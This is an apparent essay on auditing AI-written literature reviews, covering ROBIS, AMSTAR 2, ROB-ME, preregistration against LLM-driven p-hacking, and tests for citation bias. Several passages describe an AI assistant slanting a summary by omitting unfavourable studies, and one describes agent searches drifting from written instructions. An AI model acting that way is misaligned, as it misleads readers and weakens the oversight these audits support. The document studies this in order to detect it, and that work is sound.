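To assess data collection and appraisal, the auditor can compare the report with the cited papers and check whether the report discusses their quality. Under ROBIS, a second person should also check the extracted data. The auditor can tell only from the log whether an assistant made a second pass, and a second pass by the same model may repeat the first one's mistakes.

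The synthesis domain covers, among other things, whether the reviewers addressed disagreement between studies and whether the evidence they combined was complete. An auditor can judge from the report how they handled disagreement, but needs the pool to judge completeness. A narrative summary has no formula for weighting studies, so an auditor may not be able to tell from the report or the log why one study got a paragraph and another got half a sentence.

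ROBIS ends with questions about the conclusions, including whether they reflect the problems found earlier and whether the interpretation is balanced. The auditor can look for spin from the report alone, but needs the answers to the earlier questions to know which problems the report should have mentioned.

AMSTAR 2 has 16 items, seven of which Shea and colleagues consider critical.

| Critical item | Where an auditor can find the answer |
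|---|---|
| Did the reviewers register a protocol beforehand? | In neither the report nor the log, unless someone lodged a plan |
| Was the literature search adequate? | In the search log |
| Did they justify each exclusion? | The log may list the excluded studies, but often not the reasons |
| Did they assess the risk of bias in each study? | In the report |
| Were the meta-analysis methods appropriate? | In the report, if it pools results; otherwise the item doesn't apply |
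| Did they consider that risk when interpreting the results? | In the report |
| Did they investigate publication bias? | In the report, if it pools results; otherwise the item doesn't apply |

Asking the assistant afterwards why it excluded a study cannot reliably replace a record of the decision. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) caution that a model's justifications are not validated evidence of how it reached its answer.

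Shea and colleagues warn that good reporting may reflect the authors' writing skill more than how they did the review. This applies even more to language models, which can write a convincing methods section for almost anything. When a report describes its own search, the auditor should check the description against the log.

### Why the overall rating doesn't help

AMSTAR 2 requires a "no" on any item for which the report doesn't provide the information. One critical flaw lowers the overall rating to "low", and two or more lower it to "critically low". A typical narrative summary from an AI assistant has no registered protocol, no full description of its search and no list of excluded studies. These omissions are three critical flaws, so an auditor would rate the summary "critically low" before looking at any of the evidence.

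If one such summary of the invented tutoring literature fairly covered all twenty studies and another covered only the ten favourable ones, both would be rated "critically low". The rating therefore can't distinguish a slanted summary from one that is merely undocumented.

Most human-written reviews also get poor ratings. In *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025) applied both instruments to published reviews of health questions. They judged 81% to be at high risk of bias by ROBIS, and 73% to be of low or critically low quality by AMSTAR 2. By ROBIS, they judged 37 of the 68 Cochrane reviews to be at low risk of bias, compared with one of the 132 others.

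These percentages may not describe reviews in general. Of the 200 reviews, 139 came from a single earlier study, and 85% appeared before 2018, when few reviewers could have used AMSTAR 2 as a guide. But they show that ordinary reviews often fall short. For example, only about 44% had a protocol written in advance. An AI summary that gets a failing grade is therefore no different from most human-written reviews, and the grade doesn't show which conclusion the summary favors.

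The assessments were also slow. For the instrument an assessor used first, the median time was 51 minutes for AMSTAR 2 and 64 minutes for ROBIS, excluding time spent reading the review. Lunny and colleagues note that good practice calls for two independent assessors. AutoSynthesis, the system of AI agents described earlier, produced a meta-analysis in about half an hour, so one person would need about twice as long just to complete ROBIS for it.

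### Using the questions one at a time

Auditors could drop the overall rating and report the answer to each question separately. Whiting et al. and Shea et al. both advise against adding up the answers into a score, because a total can hide a serious weakness. Shea et al. also let assessors choose different critical items for a particular topic, preferably in advance. An auditor concerned with selective presentation could concentrate on the search, the exclusions, the completeness of the results and the balance of the conclusions.

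ROBIS suits audits of AI-written reviews better than AMSTAR 2 does because its "no information" answer lets an auditor distinguish a missing record from a known fault. If a summary has an unknown search method and a known gap in its evidence, the auditor could report them as such instead of recording two failures, as AMSTAR 2 would require.

Even so, assessors disagree about how to treat missing information. When Whiting and colleagues piloted ROBIS, two reviewers rated eight reviews. They disagreed on two of the 20 ratings for Cochrane reviews, which describe their methods in detail, and on 12 of the 20 for other reviews. In some cases, they had interpreted the same gap in reporting differently. AI summaries usually have more such gaps, so auditors should agree beforehand on what counts as "no information".

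Even with separate answers, most questions would not distinguish the two tutoring summaries, because neither has a protocol, a search record or a list of exclusions. They differ in whether the results are complete, and an auditor can discover that only by comparing each summary with the pool. Shea and colleagues advise assessors to watch for how reviewers pick out individual studies for a narrative summary, which is close to this problem, but AMSTAR 2 has no item that measures it.

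The instruments also omit some details that matter for AI-written work. In *Evaluating the Methodological Quality of Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Systematic Reviews*, Jay, Morgan and colleagues (2026) point out that neither ROBIS nor AMSTAR 2 records the model version, the prompts, the stages at which reviewers used AI or how people checked its work. They have drafted a separate index for these details. They also plan to match each AI-assisted review with two conventional ones and compare them using both instruments, and expect to publish the results in mid-2027.

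Their main measure will be a total score across 13 AMSTAR 2 items, despite the advice against using totals. They defend the total as a way to compare groups rather than judge individual reviews, which seems reasonable. The comparison won't settle how the instruments perform on an assistant's everyday reports, because it excludes narrative reviews and any review without a reproducible search strategy.

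### ROB-ME's table of missing results

ROB-ME comes closest to addressing selective presentation because it starts with the results a synthesis should contain. The assessor first chooses the most important meta-analyses and defines which results are eligible for each. They then make a table with a row for each eligible study and a column for each meta-analysis, and mark missing results.

For every gap, the assessor looks for a reason in sources such as trial registers, protocols and correspondence with the researchers. A gap is suspicious if the researchers planned to measure an outcome and never reported it, or gave full figures only for their significant results. It is less suspicious if a measuring instrument broke. The assessor also considers whether whole studies might be missing, then answers eight questions to reach a verdict. The most important question is whether including the missing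 results would notably change the pooled effect.

*Introducing ROB-ME*, a set of training slides by Page, Higgins and Sterne (2024), works through a meta-analysis of exercise training before lung cancer surgery. In ten trials with 617 participants, the risk of postoperative complications was 42% lower with training. Two other eligible trials had no usable result for complications, although one had planned to measure them. Every difference these two trials did report was statistically significant, which suggests that the trial researchers may have left out disappointing results. The reviewers had not searched any trial registers, and the funnel plot was slightly asymmetric. Page, Higgins and Sterne judged the risk of bias to be high.

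To adapt the table for an AI summary, the auditor can use the candidate pool as the rows and the outcomes that matter to the reader as the columns. Each cell needs the paper's result and a note of whether the summary reported it. Here is an invented example with five equally precise tutoring studies, where positive effects favour the programme.

| Study | Reading | Maths | Attendance |
|---|---|---|---|
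| A | +0.3, reported | +0.3, reported | +0.1, reported |
| B | +0.2, reported | −0.1, left out | +0.1, reported |
| C | +0.1, reported | −0.2, left out | Not measured |
| D | −0.1, left out | "Not significant", no figures | Not measured |
| E | −0.2, left out | Not measured | +0.1, left out |
| Average of reported results | +0.20 | +0.30 | +0.10 |
| Average of all available results | +0.06 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

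The summary's six results are all correct, but they make the programme look much better than the full set does. For reading, the assistant left out the two studies with unfavourable results. For maths, it left out the unfavourable results from studies B and C. A list of cited and uncited studies would not show this, because the summary cites both studies for favourable results on other outcomes. For attendance, leaving out study E made no difference. The auditor should object to an omission only when including the result would change the conclusion.

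The original purpose of ROB-ME still matters for Study D. The assistant couldn't report a figure for maths because the researchers hadn't published one. The auditor should record this as a gap in the literature, though a careful summary would have mentioned the gap.

In an ordinary ROB-ME assessment, nobody has the missing results, so the assessor has to estimate how much they might matter. But most of the results that an AI summary leaves out are in papers the auditor can read, so the auditor can often calculate their effect with simple arithmetic. Page and colleagues, who developed ROB-ME, expect its study-by-study part to take the most work but also to be the most valuable, because known gaps are easier to quantify than the effect of an unknown number of unpublished studies. This reasoning applies even more strongly when the auditor can fill in the gaps.

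Page and colleagues designed ROB-ME for meta-analyses that compare two treatments, and consider it most suitable for randomised trials. A narrative summary has no pooled effect to correct, so the auditor has to calculate one or at least compare the directions of the results. Users of ROB-ME also judge whether a result is missing because of what it showed, but the auditor can leave this open because selective presentation doesn't depend on intent. The amount of work is a larger drawback, since the auditor would have to fill in 200 cells for a pool of 50 studies and four outcomes.

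### Can language models do the assessment?

The time these instruments take would matter less if a language model could apply them reliably. In *Automated analyses of risk of bias and critical appraisal of systematic reviews*, Forero, Abreu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen to assess 20 reviews and compared the answers with those of human experts. Gemini agreed with the experts most often, with an accuracy of 58% on ROBIS and 70% on AMSTAR 2. Some of the chatbots were too lenient, which is a serious fault in an audit because it would let slanted reviews pass.

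There is more evidence on RoB 2. In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials*, Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues (2026) compared four models with published human ratings. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa ranged from 0.27 to 0.39 on 100 trials rated with the original Cochrane tool, and from 0.06 to 0.13 on another 100 rated with RoB 2.

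The models failed to retrieve publicly available trial protocols, even after correctly identifying the registration numbers. When no protocol was available, supplying the human rating for selective reporting barely improved overall agreement, so most of the disagreement had another cause. The models tended to apply a stricter standard than the human assessors.

Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, found the same strictness in ChatGPT-o3. They took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses and had a three-person panel rate each trial without seeing the original reviewers' verdicts. The model rated 34% of the trials as high risk, the panel 22% and the original reviewers 12%. The model's overall kappa was 0.23 with the panel and 0.14 with the original reviewers.

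But the kappa between the panel and the original reviewers was only 0.36, and Nyrhi and colleagues cite typical values of 0.15 to 0.20 for trained people using RoB 2. Because human raters agree so little, a model's low agreement with one set of human ratings doesn't prove that the model is wrong, and auditors have no firm standard for showing that it is right.

Two other tests reported results that look better, but in both, an assessor that always answered "low" would have scored higher than the model, because most of the human ratings were "low". Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, had o3-mini-high rate 29 trials twice with RoB 2, and counted "some concerns" and "high risk" as the same answer. Adam and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini passages that human reviewers had selected from 128 observational studies of industrial chemicals,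 and asked for ratings on a different instrument with four levels of risk.

| Test | Model's agreement with human ratings | Agreement if every answer were "low" |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, first round | 73.1% | 78.6% |
| Lai and colleagues, second round | 75.9% | 78.6% |
| Adam and colleagues, exact rating | 64.5% | 91.8% |
| Adam and colleagues, same side of the scale | 91.9% | 97.5% |

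The number of problems the models found is more informative. In Lai and colleagues' test, the Cochrane reviewers had flagged 31 domains. The model flagged 46 in the first round, including 19 of those 31. In Adam and colleagues' test, the human reviewers rated the risk as "probably high" in 25 cases, and GPT-5-mini rated 15 of those on the high side. It gave the same rating in all five repeat runs only 62% of the time.

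The models in the three RoB 2 tests date from early 2025, and newer ones may do better. But until someone tests them on the instruments for whole reviews, an auditor should check a model's verdict before accepting it.

Models may be more useful for filling in ROB-ME's table. Lai and colleagues examined the 74 ratings, out of 290, on which their model and the Cochrane reviewers differed. In 55, the model had found the same information but judged it differently. In the other 19, it had extracted different information. Most cells in the table require extracting whether a paper reports a result for maths, what the result is, and whether the summary mentions it. A model could draft those cells for a person to check against the papers. The person would still decide which outcomes matter and whether the gaps change the conclusion.

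## Does a preregistered protocol constrain an AI research assistant?

A preregistered protocol constrains human reviewers partly because a review takes so long that few people would do it twice. An AI research assistant can finish one in minutes, so its user can read the answer and then register a protocol that fits it. Registration still helps if somebody else runs the assistant, or if the final run has to use a model that doesn't exist yet. But neither arrangement stops a user from writing rules to suit studies they have already read.

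### What a protocol fixes for human reviewers

According to *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviews of observational studies, a protocol should cover the question, the definitions of exposures and outcomes, the eligibility rules, the search, the data to extract, the assessment of bias and the planned analyses. Setting each of these in advance removes a way of reaching a preferred answer. Reviewers who named depression after eight weeks as their main outcome can't quietly switch to anxiety after four weeks because that result was better. They may adapt the plan to the number and type of studies they find, but not to the results.

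PROSPERO is an international public register for such plans, set up in 2011. *The nuts and bolts of PROSPERO* explains that reviewers can change their record at almost any time, but they must explain major changes in a note, and earlier versions stay available through dated links. *An assessment of the extent to which the contents of PROSPERO records …*, which compared records with a later reporting guideline, found that just over two-thirds have more than one version. Some fields are also optional, so a registered plan can leave a lot unspecified.

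Authors who follow *The PRISMA 2020 statement* give their registration number or state that they didn't register, say where readers can find the protocol, and describe and explain any amendments. The 2009 version had no item on amendments. *The use of artificial intelligence models for interpretation and triage*, a recent protocol for a review about referral letters, goes further and provides for a dated log of every amendment, with the reason for it and its likely effect on the findings.

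Reviewers still depart from their plans. Kirkham, Altman and Williamson (2010), in *Bias Due to Changes in Specified Outcomes during the Systematic Review Process*, compared 288 Cochrane reviews with their protocols and found that 64 (22%) had a discrepancy in at least one outcome. *Adherence to Protocol Registration Among Systematic Reviews on Photobiomodulation* found departures in 29 of 129 registered reviews of light therapy. Most were minor, such as searching an extra database, but six were major, and five of those involved changed outcomes.

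A departure from a protocol isn't necessarily a sign of bias. Researchers who reviewed face-mask trials edited their PROSPERO record in September 2022, after a journal had accepted their paper, and didn't mention the edits in it. According to the published *Correction*, the edits included a new review question and a wider search, both requested by peer reviewers. An external reviewer judged the changes justified but said the paper should have acknowledged them. Registration didn't prevent the changes, but the dated record let other people check them.

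### Why speed breaks the arrangement

In most preregistered experiments, the data don't exist when the researchers commit to a plan, so they can't fit the plan to the results. Literature reviews never had that protection, because most of the studies are already in print, but the labour involved protected them instead. Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner (2026), in *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI*, note that the average review takes months or even years from registration to publication, much of it spent screening search results by hand. A reviewer who wanted to know the answer before registering would have had to do most of the review first.

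Registries can also refuse late entries, but they rely on reviewers to report how far their work has progressed. *Molecular Targeting of the Peripheral Nerve–Tumor Axis in Extracranial Solid Cancers* could not be registered in PROSPERO's section for animal studies because the team had already begun extracting data. The team deposited the protocol with another registry, the Open Science Framework, on 31 August 2026 and declared it retrospective. They state that they wrote the plan before extraction and adopted seven amendments afterwards, but before any statistical analysis. The timestamp confirms only when they deposited the document, so readers rely on the team's disclosure for the rest. It would be even harder to detect that someone had privately run an AI assistant for half an hour before registering.

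A user can also register first and still choose the answer. Suppose an assistant's conclusions vary by chance and one run in five supports the conclusion the user wants. The probability of getting at least one such run in ten is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89.

Ten runs would take about five hours and cost $15 at the speed and price of AutoSynthesis, the automated meta-analysis system described earlier. The user could then publish only the favourable run, which would have followed the protocol at every step. If the protocol didn't fix the number of runs, the user wouldn't have broken it.

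### What to register for an AI-run review

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes the same problem in behavioural experiments that use language models as participants. Researchers have many defensible choices to make, and each extra attempt takes seconds and costs pennies. To show how much the choices matter, Vaccaro tested 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

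Vaccaro's preregistration template covers the exact model version, its settings, the limits on output and retries, and the exact wording of every prompt. For systems that retrieve documents, it also covers the collection they search and how they rank results. It requires researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried while developing the experiment. Most of this transfers to literature reviews, with some additions.

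| Part of the protocol | What to fix for an AI-run review |
|---|---|
| Question | The full prompt, including any standing instructions |
| Reviewer | Model version, agent software, settings and date of use |
| Search | Databases, search strings, cut-off date and any subscriptions the assistant can use |
| Eligibility | Rules that two people would apply in the same way, and what happens to papers the assistant can't open |
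| Outcomes | Which results to report from each study, whatever they show |
| Runs | How many there will be, when each one stops and how to combine them |
| Earlier attempts | Every prompt and model the user tried before registering |

Details such as subscriptions can affect the results, since a library login nearly doubled the number of Spanish plume articles that Codex found. Fixing the search strings, however, prevents a deep research agent from writing new queries in response to what it finds, as it normally would. The alternative is to register the rule for writing queries, which is harder to check.

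A third party, such as a librarian or a journal, could then run the assistant the registered number of times and publish every report. The user could no longer pick the best run, but they could still experiment before registering. If they found a prompt and model that produced the answer they wanted, they could register those, and the third party would probably get the same answer. The last row of the table is meant to expose this, but it relies on the user's honesty.

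### Waiting for the next model

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to make practice runs less useful for p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. With language models, a researcher can do this by adjusting the prompt or settings. Under the proposal, the researcher develops the procedure on current models, then registers it with a rule for which future models will qualify. The confirmatory analysis runs on the first qualifying model released after registration, so the researcher can't tune the prompt to that model in advance.

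The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. Public language models weren't yet widely available, so the researchers assumed that none of the reviews were. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. Nobody had tried to change these people's diets, and the second day was lower about half the time. The researchers ran 20 models from four companies with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. Some prompts were slanted, for instance by describing the second day as a follow-up when people might have made healthier choices.

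They counted a result as hacked if it passed a threshold slightly above the true figure. They then checked whether the same combination passed that threshold on the next model.

| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| True figure | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Threshold for a hacked result | 3% | 53% |
| Hacked results | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
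| 95% interval for that share | 53.5 to 87.5% | 58.2 to 83.7% |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice, registering the experiment on 25 March 2026, six days before the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven combinations that had produced a hacked result on the previous model, six failed on Grok. When they simulated a researcher who deliberately registered the most promising combination, at least 60% of the hacks still failed. True effects survived a change of model about as well as a repeat on the same model. The median wait for a qualifying model was only about ten days.

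These results are less impressive than they look, because the thresholds are so low. In the full set of results, about 12% of all usable combinations of model and prompt passed the threshold for peer reviews, and about 24% did for food diaries. If success on one model did not predict success on the next, roughly 88% and 76% of the hacks would fail to carry over. The actual figure for food diaries, 73%, is close to that. Many of those hacks may have been lucky results rather than successful manipulation, and almost any fresh test would have exposed them. The peer-review hacks were more persistent relative to chance, since a hack that had worked on one model was about twice as likely as an average combination to work on the next.

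Committing in advance is still essential. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one combination that gave a hacked result, so a researcher who waited for a newer model and then experimented could often have found one. A researcher could also register many versions privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries have some defences against this, since AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions and the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo.

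Both tasks involved sorting fixed items into two categories, and a literature review differs in ways that weaken the protection. Earlier experiments showed that a user's hint can mislead most models and that models from different companies tend to favour the same papers, so changing the model would often leave the slant in place. A registered prompt would at least let readers see the hint.

The bigger difference is that the next model will read the same literature. Suppose the five tutoring studies with the worst result, −0.3, all tested programmes shorter than one school term. A user who knew this could register a reasonable-sounding rule that programmes must last at least a term. The average effect would rise from 0 to +0.1, and a better model would apply the rule more faithfully. Waiting for a new model protects against a protocol tuned to the old one, but the user can still tune the protocol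 to study results they already know.

### The Philadelphia Fed's loop

Another approach is to let the assistant make many attempts but record all of them. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, does this with four files: written instructions, a program that scores each attempt, an analysis script, and a log of every attempt. The agent may edit only the script. If a change improves the score, the agent keeps it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version, but the failed attempt stays in the log.

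When the search is over, the researcher scores the winning script once on holdout data that the agent has never had access to. Shin tested the loop by searching for the best way to combine 23 experts' predictions of growth in the euro area. Three separate searches made 661 attempts in total. On the data used for the search, all three beat a simple average of the experts, with typical errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower. On the later holdout data, the first two still beat the average, by about 6% and 19%, but the third was 9% worse, which the search data alone would not have revealed.

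The written instructions didn't fully bind the agent. They told it not to combine the chosen method with others, but also encouraged it to combine near-misses and try more radical approaches if progress stalled. All three searches drifted from the original task to some degree. Shin argues that the log shows this drift, which the final script alone would not. Shin also warns that a model's training data may include information about the holdout period, so passing the holdout test isn't proof.

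The restrictions on access and the complete log are fairly easy to apply to a literature review. Software can limit an assistant to the registered databases and record a status for every study, such as included, excluded or unreadable. The scoring program is harder to replace, because a review has no equivalent of forecast error. Scoring the conclusion would reward the assistant for reaching a particular answer. A safer score would be the share of a known set of eligible studies that the assistant found, with some of those studies held out until the end. This score would not measure how fairly the assistant described the studies it found.

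### What evidence-synthesis organisations ask for

The main guidance comes from RAISE (Responsible use of AI in Evidence Synthesis), a set of recommendations for reviewers, software developers and publishers. Cochrane and three similar organisations endorsed its aims in November 2025. Their joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) says that reviewers should decide on AI use while developing the protocol and report it there. It supplies template wording covering the tool, its version and date, its purpose, the evidence that it is good enough for this review, and its known limitations. In the finished review, authors should declare any AI that made or suggested judgements, and publish prompts and outputs where practical.

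This would help an auditor considerably, but the list omits the number of runs and any attempts the reviewers discarded. It addresses whether a tool is reliable more than whether its user was seeking a particular answer.

Cochrane advises its authors to follow RAISE's guide to choosing tools, which sorts uses of AI into five categories from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable". The guide accepts search agents such as Elicit and Undermind for getting a first sense of a literature, but not as part of the formal search for evidence. Thomas and Hair express this distinction as "Summarisation is not synthesis" on a slide in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. Many people nevertheless use deep research agents for the formal search, without running a separate one.

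Cochrane is also running its own study of two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which it chose from 48 submissions. Gartlehner describes the plan in *Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods*. The study, known as CESAR, is modeled on drug trials that compare several treatments with one control group and drop those that do badly. In updates of 10 to 15 Cochrane reviews, researchers compare people working alone with partly and fully automated screening and data extraction. They repeat each fully automated task ten times in one day to see how stable the results are. A tool fails at screening if it finds fewer than 80% of the relevant records, or if the upper end of the 95% interval is below 95%.

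The researchers also plan to measure how errors affect the meta-analyses, which recall doesn't measure. In September 2026, Cochrane (2026) expected findings later that year. The findings will apply to tools working inside a planned review with a human comparison, so they won't show how a general-purpose assistant behaves when someone asks it a question.

Existing tests of such tools offer little reassurance. *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well* (Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, June 2026) examined 229 studies that had tested language models on 440 review tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, the studies scored an average of 0.12 for reporting information about a protocol and 0.30 for reporting details of the model. One basic safeguard is to set the test data aside before adjusting the prompt, so that nobody can keep rewording the prompt until the test score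 looks good. The studies reported doing this for only one of the 440 tasks, though some researchers may have done it without mentioning it. Meanwhile, the studies claimed better performance than a comparator in about 65% of tasks.

### Writing the protocol afterwards, without seeing the summary

Most AI summaries will have no protocol. An auditor can partly make up for this by asking someone who hasn't read the summary to write one. The auditor gives that person only the user's question, reworded if it was leading. "Why should we ban bottled water?" might become "What happened in places that banned bottled water?" The protocol writer sets the eligibility rules, the main outcomes and the weight to give different kinds of study, using the *COSMOS-E* list as a checklist. The auditor files a dated copy of the protocol before anyone compares it with the summary.

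The invented table of five tutoring studies in the previous section shows why whoever writes the protocol shouldn't see the summary first. That summary was fair about attendance but far too favourable about maths. An auditor who chose the main outcome after reading it could clear it by picking attendance or condemn it by picking maths. The dated protocol therefore also protects the summary's author from an auditor who prefers one verdict.

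Once the rules are fixed, the auditor uses them to build the candidate pool, then lists the eligible studies the summary left out, the ineligible ones it relied on, and the main outcomes it replaced with others. These differences aren't necessarily faults. If about a fifth of Cochrane reviews depart from their own protocols, an AI summary will often depart from a protocol that someone else wrote after the summary. To allow for this, two people could write protocols independently, and the auditor could object only to omissions that change the conclusion under both.

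A specialist may be the wrong person to write the protocol because they already know which studies a rule would exclude, as the user with the tutoring studies did. A librarian or a methodologist from another field could draft it, and a specialist could check that the terms make sense before the auditor files it.

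## How can an auditor compare what was cited with what could have been cited?

An auditor can test for selective presentation by listing the studies an AI summary could have cited and checking whether it cited the favourable ones more often than the rest. A single short summary rarely has enough citations to give a clear result, so the test works better on a batch of summaries from the same assistant. The test does not detect summaries that cite a fair set of studies but draw the wrong conclusion from them.

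### From a list of studies to a table

*Citation bias* (Gøtzsche, 2021) describes an early example of this comparison, a 1987 study of the reference lists of drug trials in rheumatoid arthritis. For each list, Gøtzsche compared the share of cited trials that favoured the new drug with the share among all similar trials published more than two years earlier, which the trial's authors could have known about. The list was more favourable than this pool in 44 cases, less favourable in 22 and neutral in 10.

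The same comparison works for an AI summary:

1. Write the eligibility rules without reading the summary, and file a dated copy.
2. Assemble the candidate pool by searching for every eligible study that was available on the day the assistant ran.
3. Ask two assessors who haven't seen the summary to record each study's direction and rate its quality.
4. Mark the studies that the summary cites.
5. Test whether citation depends on direction, allowing for quality, age and access.

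The assessors have to finish rating the studies before anyone marks which ones the summary cited, because someone who knows which studies it omitted can easily find reasons to call them weak.

Assessors also make honest mistakes. Huang and colleagues asked doctoral researchers to check claims from AI reports in their own fields, and hid some claims with known answers among them. The researchers judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. After reviewing the verdicts and evidence of three increasingly capable AI checkers, they judged 90.9% correctly. Deciding which way one trial points is usually easier than checking a claim against a whole literature, but an auditor could still test assessors by hiding a few studies whose direction is already settled among the ones they assess.

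The invented tutoring literature has ten favourable studies and ten others. Suppose a summary cites seven of the favourable ones and one of the others.

| | Cited | Not cited |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 7 | 3 |
| Other | 1 | 9 |

The odds of citation are 7 to 3 for a favourable study and 1 to 9 for any other, so the odds ratio is (7 × 9) / (3 × 1) = 21. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the assistant had picked its eight studies at random. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight studies from twenty. Of these, 1,200 include exactly seven favourable studies and 45 include eight. Counting the equally uneven choices in the other direction as well,

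*p* = 2 × (1,200 + 45) / 125,970 ≈ 0.02.

The preference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 2 to 250.

### How selectively do people cite?

Human authors also prefer favourable studies, so an auditor can compare an assistant with them. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traces a belief about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many papers stated that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that the protein damages the fibres. Greenberg collected all 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the citations between them.

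Four influential papers had data supporting the claim, and six others had data that weakened or contradicted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, or about 50 each, while the other six received about two each. Two of those six came from the laboratory that had produced all four supporting papers, so citing authors seem to have been avoiding the findings rather than the researchers.

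Greenberg also found that some papers cited unfavourable data as if it were favourable, which a simple count of citations would miss. One study had found neither β amyloid nor its precursor protein in three of five patients, and the precursor in only a "few fibres" in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation. An auditor should therefore check that the summary describes each cited result as the assessors coded it.

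About 95% of the citation chains supporting the claim passed through four review articles from one research group, none of which had new data. The pool should include each dataset only once. Otherwise, an assistant that cites a study and three reviews of it will appear to have four pieces of evidence.

*Scientific citations favor positive results* (Duyx, Urlings and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 studies of citation bias. Articles with statistically significant results received 1.6 times as many citations as those without (95% interval 1.3 to 1.8). Articles whose authors reported support for their hypothesis received 2.7 times as many as others (2.0 to 3.7). The evidence for bias was strongest in biomedicine and weakest in the natural sciences. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol A*, a study of research on a chemical used in plastics, found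 that publications reporting harm were 1.5 times more likely to be cited than those with negative results.

Even this review of citation bias had an incomplete pool. Gøtzsche notes that it omitted the 1987 study and a later one from the same research group, although both had "reference bias" in their titles and the reviewers' own search term finds them.

The tutoring summary cited 70% of the favourable studies and 10% of the others, a ratio of seven. That is well above the human averages, although those describe citations accumulated over many papers rather than in one summary.

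### What a handful of citations can prove

An assistant with a preference closer in size to a human's might cite six favourable studies and two others, a ratio of three. The auditor would then get a *p*-value of 0.17 and couldn't rule out chance. The table shows other results for the same pool of twenty studies.

| Favourable studies cited | Other studies cited | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.21 |
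| 4 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.02 |

A summary with four or fewer citations can't fail this test at the usual threshold of 0.05, however one-sided its choices. In a much larger pool with the same even split, the smallest summary that could reach the threshold would have six citations, all favourable. Even with eight citations, a summary would give a significant result only about 29% of the time if the assistant's preference corresponded to a true odds ratio of 5. A non-significant result therefore doesn't show that the assistant chose its citations without preference.

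An auditor can combine summaries to detect bias without having to show that any single summary is significantly biased. If two summaries on different questions each cite six of ten favourable studies and two of ten others, the combined *p* is about 0.02. Gøtzsche describes a similar approach applied to 38 narrative reviews that recommended physical measures against house dust mites for people with asthma. Of these reviews, 27 cited a more favourable set of trials than the available ones, one cited a less favourable set and 10 were neutral.

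The combined result describes how the assistant tends to select studies, so it can't show that a particular summary is slanted. The table of cited and uncited studies is still useful to someone reading one summary, even without a *p*-value. If a summary cites three favourable studies and omits ten unfavourable ones from the pool, the reader should know that, whether or not chance could explain the selection.

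### Allowing for quality, age and access

An assistant may cite favourable studies more often because they are better, newer or easier to open. With enough citations, an auditor can separate these explanations using logistic regression,

log(odds of citation) = β₀ + β₁ × direction + β₂ × quality + β₃ × age + β₄ × access,

where exp(β₁) is the odds ratio for direction among studies that are otherwise alike. Eight citations are far too few to estimate all these effects. For a small pool, the auditor can compare favourable and unfavourable studies within groups, such as those that are free to read.

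A study's age can make citation look biased in either direction. In a set of reviews of pneumococcal vaccines that Gøtzsche discusses, unsupportive trials were twice as likely to be cited as supportive ones. But all seven adult trials published before 1980 were supportive, and six of the seven later ones weren't, so the reviewers may have preferred recent work rather than unsupportive results. Raw citation counts instead favor older studies, which have had more time to be cited. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water and childhood asthma* adjusts for this by dividing each paper's citations by the number it could have received. The most cited paper, from 2003, had 26 citations, or 76% of its possible total, while a paper from 2011 had only 11, or 92% of its possible total.

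Adjusting for which studies the assistant could open can hide a slant in the statistics, even though the summary is still slanted. Suppose all eight studies cited in the tutoring summary were free to read, along with only two uncited ones, one favourable and one unfavourable. Among the free studies, the assistant cited seven of the eight favourable ones and one of the two others, which gives a *p*-value of 0.38. The auditor can no longer tell whether the assistant preferred favourable studies or just used what it could open, but the summary represents the evidence as badly as before. The unadjusted comparison, which includes studies the assistant couldn't open, is still needed to show readers how far the citations lean. The adjusted comparison helps the developer find out why.

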